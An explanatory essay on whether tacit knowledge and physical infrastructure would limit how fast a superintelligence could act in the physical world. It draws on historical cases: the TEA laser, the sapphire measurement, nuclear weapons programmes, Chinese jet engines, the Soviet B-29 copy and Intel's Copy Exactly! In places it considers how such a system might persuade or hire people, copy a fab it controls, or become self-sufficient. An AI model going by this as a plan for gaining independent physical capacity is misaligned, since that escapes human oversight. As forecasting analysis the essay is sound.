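# Tacit knowledge and physical infrastructure as limits on how fast a superintelligence could act

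## What is meant by tacit knowledge, and why might it slow a superintelligence?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright or get good results from an unreliable machine. Philosophers and social scientists use the idea to explain why techniques often spread more slowly than the documents that describe them. It matters for AI forecasts because AI systems learn largely from written and recorded material. A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would begin as software running in data centres. To change much outside them, it would need practical skills that may not appear in any text. It would also need physical infrastructure: the mines, factories, chip plants, power supply, data centres and robots that AI systems require to run and multiply.

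Suppose a superintelligence has read every paper, patent and manual on chipmaking and needs a chip made. It can write the design itself, since a design is a file. If an existing production line can make the design, the system can send the file to a company with a fab (a factory that makes computer chips) and wait its turn while the company's staff and machines produce the chip. If no existing line can make it, or if the system wants its own fab, published physics and chemistry would help, but a chipmaker has to get other things right too. Dan Wang's essay *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, which draws on his study of the semiconductor industry, lists some of them, including how to store wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much electric current to use at each stage. He thinks anyone with detailed instructions but no experience of fabrication is likely to make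 a mess. In a fab, that would mean a low yield, which is the share of chips from a line that work.

### Explicit, tacit and local knowledge

Explicit knowledge takes the form of words, symbols, drawings or files, which anyone can copy without meeting the person who first had it. Tacit knowledge is passed on through practice or personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) locates it in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The paper's full definition, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Most of the dispute about AI is over whether such knowledge cannot be written down or merely has not been. A system can get knowledge that people have merely not written down by asking enough questions or taking enough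 measurements, but if nobody can write it down, the system has to acquire it some other way or do without.

Local knowledge is knowledge of one particular machine, site or supplier. It may be easy to state but not written down anywhere. For example, one of two etching machines of the same model might drift out of adjustment the morning after a cleaning. The technician who runs it could explain this in a sentence, but nobody has asked, and the manual only describes the model in general. Know-how, the practical ability to make something work, usually combines explicit, tacit and local knowledge, and even the people who have it would struggle to say how much of each.

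A missing item can be very small. Carrigan tells how Iranian engineers, who had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, found that a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. They eventually traced the fault to assembly technicians working with bare hands. A drop of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The remedy was to wear fabric gloves during assembly. The engineers found it by trial and error, without needing a foreign expert, but they lost the centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably weeks of work. The story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so the details deserve some caution, but it gives a sense of how long one unrecorded fact can delay a project.

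### Polanyi: knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that a person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*).

Polanyi explained why people have trouble describing their own skills. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on his awareness of many small muscular acts. Polanyi calls the attention to the whole "focal" and the reliance on the parts "subsidiary", and he holds that nobody can focus on a part and rely on it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Because a performer can use the parts of a skill only while attending to something else, he describes them poorly.

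Recognition also depends on knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The likeness served only as one clue among others, though the same witness might pick the man out of a line-up at once. Medical students read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but Polanyi says this reading is useless until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

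He accepted, up to a point, the obvious objection that a scientist with a camera can study the cyclist and write down what the muscles do. But people rode bicycles before anyone made such a study, so they knew something they could not put into words. And a pupil who has learnt each part of a skill still has to work out how to combine them by his own effort, because instruction cannot teach this.

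Cycling also shows how much the reply concedes to machines. Polanyi himself gave the rule for staying upright. A rider who is leaning at a small angle α while moving at speed v must steer into the lean, along a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α.

A cyclist leaning at a small angle α stays balanced by turning so that the outward push per unit of mass, v²/r, cancels the pull of gravity, which is about gα (v is the speed, r is the radius of the turn, and g is the acceleration due to gravity). No human can ride by working this out, though the sociologist Harry Collins has pointed out that a robot with much faster reactions might. An engineer can therefore sometimes explain what a cyclist knows how to do but cannot put into words.

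### Collins: relational, somatic and collective

Collins came to think that Polanyi's term covered several kinds of knowledge that feel alike to a learner. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted them by why nobody has written them down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of a high-voltage gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Others had seen a working device, in which the capacitor hung upside down just above the electrode, and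 copied that arrangement. This made their connecting lead short, which gave it low inductance (little resistance to a sudden change of current), so their lasers could work even if they had never thought about inductance. The explanation became widely known only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the nature of the human body and brain. Examples are balancing on a bicycle and touch-typing, where a skilled typist slows down if she thinks about the keys. Collins regards this as a fact about people, not about typing, since a machine could scan a page and retype it faster than any typist. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this changes the subject, because whether a machine can type has no bearing on how a human typist knows what she knows. The objection looks right as philosophy, but it matters much less for a forecast, because the finished chip is the same whether the controller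 that ran the production line had knowledge of the process or only a mechanism that did the job.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and an individual has it only by taking part. Collins and Thorne contrast a military salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to change with the company and the occasion. Some technical judgements also depend on this kind of knowledge. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One granted that it was professionally done, but they all declined to follow it up, for reasons such as the unfamiliar journal, the unknown author and a style they associated with cranks. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking with one another, in groups that AI systems do not get to join.

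Collective tacit knowledge, the kind Collins thought machines could not have, has drawn the most criticism. Taber (2013), a specialist in science education, reviewed the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. He suggests that if people can pick up the cues for how to behave, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. He also doubts that knowledge can reside in society separately from its people, since they are its only source of knowledge. He objects to the relational kind as well, because a fact that one person can state and another has never heard is explicit knowledge for the first and ignorance for the second. Collins had qualified his claim, writing that nobody could make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he has since softened it somewhat. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024)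 finds that neural networks that learn from human language come much closer to human socialisation than older AI did. He allows that systems able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day acquire the equivalent of a child's upbringing.

Relational knowledge is the kind a machine could obtain most easily, since it is tacit only because nobody has said it or written it down. The machine would still need access to the people or the equipment, and firms guard their secrets. Collins and Thorne add that the supply never runs out, because each new technique brings tricks that nobody has yet described. That would be an obstacle for a system that follows human work at a distance. It is less clear that it would hinder a system that invented the techniques itself, since the newest tricts would be its own. Somatic knowledge is harder to obtain because the machine needs some kind of body, though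 it need not use that body as a human would. Collective knowledge is the hardest, but it is uncertain how much of it chipmaking demands. Local custom has no effect on whether a wafer works, though it does affect how people decide which colleague's report to trust.

Philosophers also use the term in other ways. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Claims about whether a machine can have tacit knowledge therefore mean little without a stated definition.

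### Wang: tools, instructions and process knowledge

Wang divides technology into tools, explicit instructions, and process knowledge, which is experience that is hard to write down as instructions. In his kitchen example, the pots, pans and stove are the tools, and the recipe is the instructions. Someone who has never cooked should not be expected to make a great dish, however good the equipment or detailed the recipe.

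He ranks process knowledge above tools and blueprints. TSMC, Intel and Samsung, the leading chipmakers when he wrote, were each investing more than $10 billion a year, but he says that any company with enough capital can buy the tools, and that the blueprints are hard to follow without the experience that went into them. He also thinks process knowledge decays when factories close. The caretakers of the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan have torn down and rebuilt the wooden building every twenty years for some 1,200 years, so that the older generation can teach the younger how to do it.

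Wang's essay argues for manufacturing, and he does not measure how much process knowledge contributes. He also counts as process knowledge things that a fab could write down for its own staff, such as how to store a wafer or enter a clean room. A good part of what he describes would therefore be relational knowledge in Collins's sense, unavailable to an outsider but available to an AI system that the chipmaker itself had installed. Process knowledge does not always stay in people's heads, either. Wang observes that the countries with the strongest engineering communities also lead in production machinery, because they embed what they know in new tools. A novice can also make up for missing process knowledge by trying again. A cook who spoils a dinner loses only an evening, but a spoiled batch of wafers is far more expensive, so how much a novice loses by starting without process knowledge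 depends heavily on the price and length of each attempt.

### Four sources of delay

Arguments that the physical world would slow a superintelligence often conflate four problems with different remedies: missing knowledge, experiments that take time, the lack of a means to do physical work, and industrial facilities that still have to be built.

Knowledge is missing here when somebody can already do a task but the system cannot find out how. More intelligence helps with this, and so does access. A system that can question engineers, watch them through cameras and read their machines' logs is far better placed to find out than one that has only the published papers.

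Some questions can only be answered by experiment, and experiments take time. A new chip process has to run from start to finish before anyone can measure its yield. A cleverer experimenter may need fewer trials, but each one still takes as long as the chemistry takes. The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can avoid this delay.

Having no way to do physical work is a separate problem from lacking tacit knowledge. A system may know that a technician should wear gloves but have no technician. It then has to hire people, persuade them to help, or build robots.

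Physical plant takes time to put in place, even for an owner who has the knowledge and the labour. The lead time is the time between ordering a piece of equipment and having it in use. For a chip fab, it includes constructing the building as well as waiting for the machines.

These delays can overlap, so the total may be less than their sum. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and learning to run it takes one. The whole job takes three years if staff can learn during construction, in a simulator or another fab, but four if they can start only once the machines are in place. One kind of delay can also turn into another. The Iranian engineers lacked a piece of knowledge, so they had to run experiments to make up for it.

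Some writers hold that the four together would delay a superintelligence by years or decades. They argue that know-how comes only with long practice, that the machines that make advanced chips depend on suppliers nobody can quickly replace, and that a superintelligence would need human industry for a long time. The pseudonymous dnhkng makes a similar argument in *The Silicon Leash*, citing monopolies in the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuit patterns on wafers), fabs that cost $20–40 billion and tacit knowledge that "can't be designed around".

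Others expect little delay. They argue that a superintelligence could recover most know-how from measurements and willing human helpers, choose its experiments well enough to need only a few, and direct human workers until robots took over. An industrial explosion would follow, in which machines build more machines without human labour and production accelerates.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about the extreme case of self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could keep themselves running and multiply if every human were gone. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it is nearly imminent. Lee, who writes for the publication Understanding AI, thinks it might never happen.

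## Can laboratories and weapons programmes work from written records alone?

Sociologists have studied this question by tracking how particular techniques spread, or failed to spread, between groups of scientists. The best-known study is about a cheap laser.

### Building a laser from the literature

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. It sent the current across the line of the beam, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It is the laser whose capacitor had to hang upside down above the electrode. The equipment cost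 £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built one could build the simpler version in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied the seven British laboratories that, by the summer of 1971, had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one who else was working on it. He checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, searching grant applications and looking for papers that cited the Canadian work. These checks turned up no laboratory he had missed. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on to Britain.

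Nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

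Even a visit did not guarantee success. One British group built what was, as far as its members could tell, an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up. Copying was difficult because the people with working lasers did not fully know why the lasers worked. One developer told Collins that he had four theories that contradicted one another. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised only from past experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant.

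The electrodes caused a different sort of trouble. For one model, the laboratory that had developed it passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory could not achieve this precision. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked, so the precision was unnecessary. Collins estimates that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, though the fact could have been put in a letter.

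Scientists withheld some of the information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but often volunteered nothing more, and a visitor who did not know what mattered could not ask about it. The British universities saw one another as competitors and shared little. The study therefore does not cleanly test how much know-how can be conveyed in writing, because many of the writers were holding things back.

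Collins did not rule out that a laboratory could build the laser from published sources, and he accepted that one might reinvent it without reading anything. He notes that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more elaborate version. By the time he wrote, a journal had printed an unusually full set of instructions, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory was trying to follow them. It first telephoned the people who had written the article to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work.

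### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The second study is about a measurement. A struck bell goes on ringing for a time that depends on how quickly it loses energy, and physicists describe this with a quality factor, Q. If an object vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibration after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q),

where A₀ is the size at the start. A high Q means a long ring. Around 1980 a team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University began to report values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. A small crystal with that Q, vibrating 40,000 times a second, would take about 37 minutes to fall to half its starting amplitude. The designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of such a material, because a high Q keeps noise out of the signal.

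Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result and got much lower figures. Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that the first Western success came at Glasgow in June 1999.

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a vacuum chamber from a single loop of thread, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration die away. Energy leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and any leak makes the crystal look worse than it is. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. He left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on it. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece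 was not as good as he had said. He came back the next summer with another piece, and they got their result after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned sounds trivial. Checkhov hung his crystals on a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and draw off its energy. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He also accepted a poorer vacuum until the final run, which halved the two and a half hours Glasgow had spent pumping air out of the chamber before each measurement. Over a hundred runs, that would save about 125 hours.

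The thread also needed grease where it touched the crystal. The Russians had said so in a book and recommended pork fat, but there were no words for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin, so the laboratory notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread.

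The group's leader thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Before the visits, if several runs gave the same figure, they had been inclined to accept it as the Q of the crystal. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one small thing after another. A week beside him had also convinced them that the Russian figures were real, although they had never seen a high reading, so they kept trying through months of failure. A superintelligence would not need to learn patience, but it would still have to decide which of many reported results deserved a hundred runs.

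Collins sorted the missing knowledge into five kinds. The first was knowledge that people conceal or that journals have no room for. The last was ability that nobody can put into words, such as the ability to form sentences in one's native language. He found examples of the first four but none of the last. He also thought a small change in how scientists write would help. If a paper stated how many attempts the first success had taken, and how many a new sample still took, readers would at least know how long to persist.

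Collins attributes only some of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge, so it is a poor measure of how long tacit knowledge can slow people down. The Cold War also kept the two communities apart, some Western scientists doubted the results, and others suspected that the Russians had special crystals grown for military use. Once the two groups began exchanging visits, success took about a year. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

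### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

A skill that nobody practises is lost when the last people who had it die, even if written records survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could therefore be uninvented, in an "important (though qualified) sense". If every country stopped designing and making them for about two generations, later engineers could not build them just by copying the surviving drawings. They would have to reinvent part of the technology, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time.

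In the version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), their evidence came from the wartime history of Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, and from the histories of later national programmes. They asked interviewees about the design process and kept to unclassified matters. They considered the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

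Theory was a bad guide to the size of the job at Los Alamos. The physicists had expected the difficulty to lie in producing the nuclear material. In a newspaper summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

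Later designers depended heavily on what they called judgement, a feel for how a small change would affect the whole. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis estimates that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, he writes, the United States had only 50 people at that level. Designers used nuclear tests to check their judgement, so it is hard to say how much of the ten years came from slow human learning and how much from waiting for tests, which would have delayed a quicker learner too.

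Later weapons programmes give imperfect evidence of how far documents can replace experience. The Soviet Union had detailed papers from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project, as Dennis points out. But it also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so a lack of know-how was not its only obstacle. Britain had Fuchs himself and others who had worked at Los Alamos, but an American law of 1946 cut off further help. It also had to reinvent much of the work, partly because British engineers changed the design to address their own safety concerns.

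The early failures of the second US weapons laboratory may reflect the risks of a new design more than the limits of written records. The government opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, and its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests were fizzles, and one left the tower that held the device standing. But Livermore had set out to make weapons completely unlike the existing ones, with novel materials.

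Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will fail more often early on, spend more and take longer, but a state with enough money, time and determination will probably succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own count supports him. By the mid-1990s five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, and observers widely agreed that three more had, or had once had, the capacity to make them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as just one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials and institutions.

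### A design from the open literature

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory tested whether written knowledge was enough to design a nuclear weapon. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to produce a credible design from public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it was meant to show what an unspecified country without nuclear weapons might achieve.

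The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical support. They could communicate with the monitoring committee only in writing, because its members knew a great deal about weapons and the laboratory did not want their facial expressions to reveal that the physicists had found something important.

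The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work lasted until the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years. By then the physicists had a complete design, which they considered credible without a test.

It is uncertain how good the design was. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) picks out fragments of the laboratory's own review from the released report, from which officials had removed most of the substance. The reviewers ran calculations with programs that the three physicists were not allowed to use, and their results disagreed with the physicists' figures. They also thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein found no evidence that the design was a success, and thought it misleading to cite the experiment as proof that such weapons are easy to design.

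The documents the National Security Archive has published are some evidence against his view. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice from the time also calls the design "workable", though its author had learned about it from a briefing and not checked the calculations. Decades later, one of the physicists recalled Frank telling them privately that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The technical reasons for Frank's opinion remain secret. On balance, the design would probably have worked to some degree, perhaps less well than its designers expected.

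If so, three capable beginners used reading and calculation to work out much of what had occupied some of the world's best physicists twenty years earlier. They had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on two decades of published research. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly. A superintelligence would presumably do this kind of work much better, so the experiment gives some reason to think that designing a bomb from public sources would not delay it for long.

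The experiment did not test manufacture. The report assumed that the country already had workshops, specialised plants and a place for trials. It estimated that the facilities for making the material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Wellerstein remarks that designing such a device on paper is trivial compared with making its parts and putting them together safely. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on.

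### How far the cases can be trusted

These are only a few cases, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Collins said that the TEA laser was probably unusually suitable for his argument, since the field was new and the skill was in visible equipment. He studied the sapphire measurement because it had proved hard to repeat. Researchers don't write case studies of the many techniques that people learn easily from a paper. Measuring how often written instructions are enough would require giving a random sample of published techniques to competent strangers and counting how many they got to work. None of these studies did that, but they do establish that skilled people with good documents sometimes fail, and they show in detail how.

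None of them involved a reader far more able than the writers, either. In the laser study, better theory might have supplied some of what was missing. A system that could accurately calculate the electric field between the electrodes might have noticed that a banister rail was good enough. It might also have realised that the transformer was important before anyone at the Canadian laboratory did. The right amount of grease on a thread looks harder to calculate, and trial and error may well be quicker.

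Techniques also get easier as they age. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Physicists in the 1930s found it very hard to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without help from someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. A company can now order an accelerator from a manufacturer. Two Canadian firms were already selling TEA lasers when Collins wrote, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. A superintelligence with money could therefore buy equipment that replaces much of the old know-how, and would have to find or rediscover the tricks only for techniques that nobody yet sells.

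The delays that can be dated range from months to a few years: about six months for the electrodes, a year for sapphire once the visits had begun, and four years for a Soviet programme that also had to build its factories. Most of these delays involved a single device or measurement. An advanced factory relies on many processes, each with its own tricks, so the total delay would depend on how many processes engineers could work on at once.

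## Why is a blueprint not enough to copy an advanced industry?

One small group can learn to make a benchtop laser work, but a fighter aircraft or a chip plant depends on thousands of people at hundreds of companies, none of whom understands the whole. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to copy than they were a century ago, even for a country that has stolen the designs. Many scholars of international relations had assumed instead that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by skipping the cost of research.

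### More parts and smaller tolerances

By Gilli and Gilli's count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Trouble often arises between parts that work well on their own. Among n parts, the number of pairs that might interfere with each other is

n(n − 1)/2,

which comes to 44,850 for 300 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never affect each other, so nobody has 45 billion checks to make, but the work can still grow faster than the number of parts. Parts have also become less forgiving. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a jet engine, and three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

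To use the drawings, an imitator therefore needs laboratories, test sites, machine tools and staff who have built similar things before. Gilli and Gilli call this absorptive capacity. During the Cold War, a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. The Soviet Union lacked equipment rather than skill, and it later got suitable machines from a Japanese company that broke export controls to sell them.

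Copying an advanced industry also takes knowledge that the drawings leave out, and that knowledge is spread across many people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 have worked on the newer F-35. A defector from the F-35 programme could bring only a small part of what the team knows. A superintelligence could master all the specialities at once, which no spy or foreign engineer has done, but it would still have to find out what nobody had recorded.

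Sometimes even the original maker doesn't know every detail a process depends on. In the 1980s the United States made a material for nuclear warheads under the code name Fogbank. When it wanted more, few records remained and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making the material again took about ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli, though they put the cost at $69 million in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019). Scientists at Los Alamos later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original workers could not have written this down, because they had never noticed it. A better chemist with a sample of the old material might have found the answer sooner.

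### Stealth fighters and jet engines

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two attempts to catch up with a rival's military technology. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery, yet it copied the new type within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and its engineers could examine an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. China commissioned the J-20 in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judge it still inferior to the American F-22, which had become operational in 2005.

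Engines gave the most trouble. China's J-20 fighter flew first with Russian engines and then with an older Chinese type, because the engine its designers wanted was not ready. One of the intended engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had still not found the main cause, according to an anonymous source. The engines on an earlier fighter, which China had copied from a Russian one, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for those on the original. China was not short of money. It spent about $22 billion developing combat engines between 2010 and 2015.

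The two cases differ in more than complexity. China had worked with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it had a long way to come. The J-20 took roughly as long to reach service as the F-22, about twenty years, so copying seems to have saved China little time, but China did not stay permanently behind. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved 14 to 20 per cent of the cost, although the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Their evidence on the J-20's electronics is mostly indirect. They reason that a country that struggled with the engine is unlikely to have done better with the software, which is harder.

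In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20 whose exhaust matched that of the intended engine, the WS-15, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) reports that the aircraft is entering service with the WS-15, which is estimated to produce more thrust than the F-22's engine. After only a few months, it is too early to know whether the engine is reliable. China lacked the know-how to build it and flew with substitutes for well over a decade, but its engineers have apparently now worked out most of what they were missing.

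More intelligence would probably have helped most with diagnosis, such as working out why an engine exploded, and less with proving that a fix would last. Aakash writes in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”* that a turbine blade has to survive 30,000 hours of flight, which is nearly three and a half years without a break. Engineers can speed up such tests by running parts hotter or harder, but they then have to assume that the part wears out the same way it would in normal use.

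Gilli and Gilli add in their newspaper article that stolen data is most useful to a country that is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left. A superintelligence working inside an existing aerospace company would often be in that position, but one with only the stolen files would not. They also thought AI could only complement human creativity and intuition, but they were judging the systems of 2019.

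### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The strongest counterexample is the Soviet copy of the B-29, the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. In 1944 three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. Engineers under the designer Andrei Tupolev took one bomber apart, kept another whole for reference and used the third for training. They recorded about 105,000 parts, and hundreds of factories and institutes worked to reproduce them. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, just under two years after the order. Soviet factories later built more than 800.

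Tupolev's team managed this without Boeing's help. The case is also hard to reconcile with Gilli and Gilli's count, in which even an aircraft of the 1950s had only tens of thousands of components. People count parts in different ways, so the number of parts alone is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to copy.

It mattered more that the Soviet engineers had three complete aircraft. They could weigh, cut up and test every part, while China had only files on the F-22 and the wreck of a different aeroplane. Soviet industry was also close to the American level in the relevant areas. The Tu-4 used a Soviet engine from a family that began with an American design built under licence in the 1930s, so Tupolev did not have to copy the engine, which later gave China so much trouble. His team could also adapt the design to Soviet materials. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and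 Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so the engineers recalculated thicknesses throughout the airframe. The finished aircraft weighed only about 1 per cent more than the original. A bomber can tolerate that difference, but slightly uneven panels may make a stealth aircraft show up on radar.

Soviet industry took two years to get its copy of the B-29 into the air, about as long as Boeing had needed to get from a contract for prototypes in 1940 to a first flight in September 1942. The Tu-4 then needed another two years of tests and corrections before it entered service in 1949. Faster thinking could have shortened the measuring and recalculation, and perhaps some of the corrections, but the factories would still have had to set up production of thousands of unfamiliar parts.

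### Copy Exactly!

Tupolev's team copied many details without knowing whether they mattered. The American chipmaker Intel later made this practice a rule for its own plants, under the name Copy Exactly!

A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a fault at any of them can ruin it. If each of n steps leaves a chip sound with probability p, and faults occur independently, the yield is

Y = pⁿ.

If making a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of the chips work. If each step succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent do. A difference too small to notice at any one step can therefore reduce a plant's output of working chips by two fifths.

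Chipmakers usually develop a process in one plant and then move it to others. Engineers at the receiving plant used to adjust the process to suit their equipment or to improve it, and yields could take a long time to recover. Under the Copy Exactly! method, they install the same models of machine, use the same settings and chemicals, and reproduce details such as the pipework. They then compare measurements from the two plants at each stage and look for the cause of any difference. Engineers must get approval for any proposed improvement, and if it works, all the plants adopt it together.

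The method lets a company reproduce know-how that nobody has put into words. If the length of a gas pipe affects the result, the second plant gets the right length even if nobody has realised that it matters. A superintelligence with a better theory of the process could leave out the precautions that make no difference. Once it controlled one working fab, it could also use the method as it stands to have the plant copied, without first discovering every trick in it. An outsider cannot do this, because the method requires access to the original plant and the same suppliers.

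### TSMC in Arizona

The Taiwanese company TSMC already made most of the world's advanced chips when it announced in 2020 that it would build a factory in Phoenix, Arizona. It planned to start production there in 2024, but in July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, delayed the start to 2025. He said that the site had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment, and that TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. The company had already sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more. By the summer of 2024, about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

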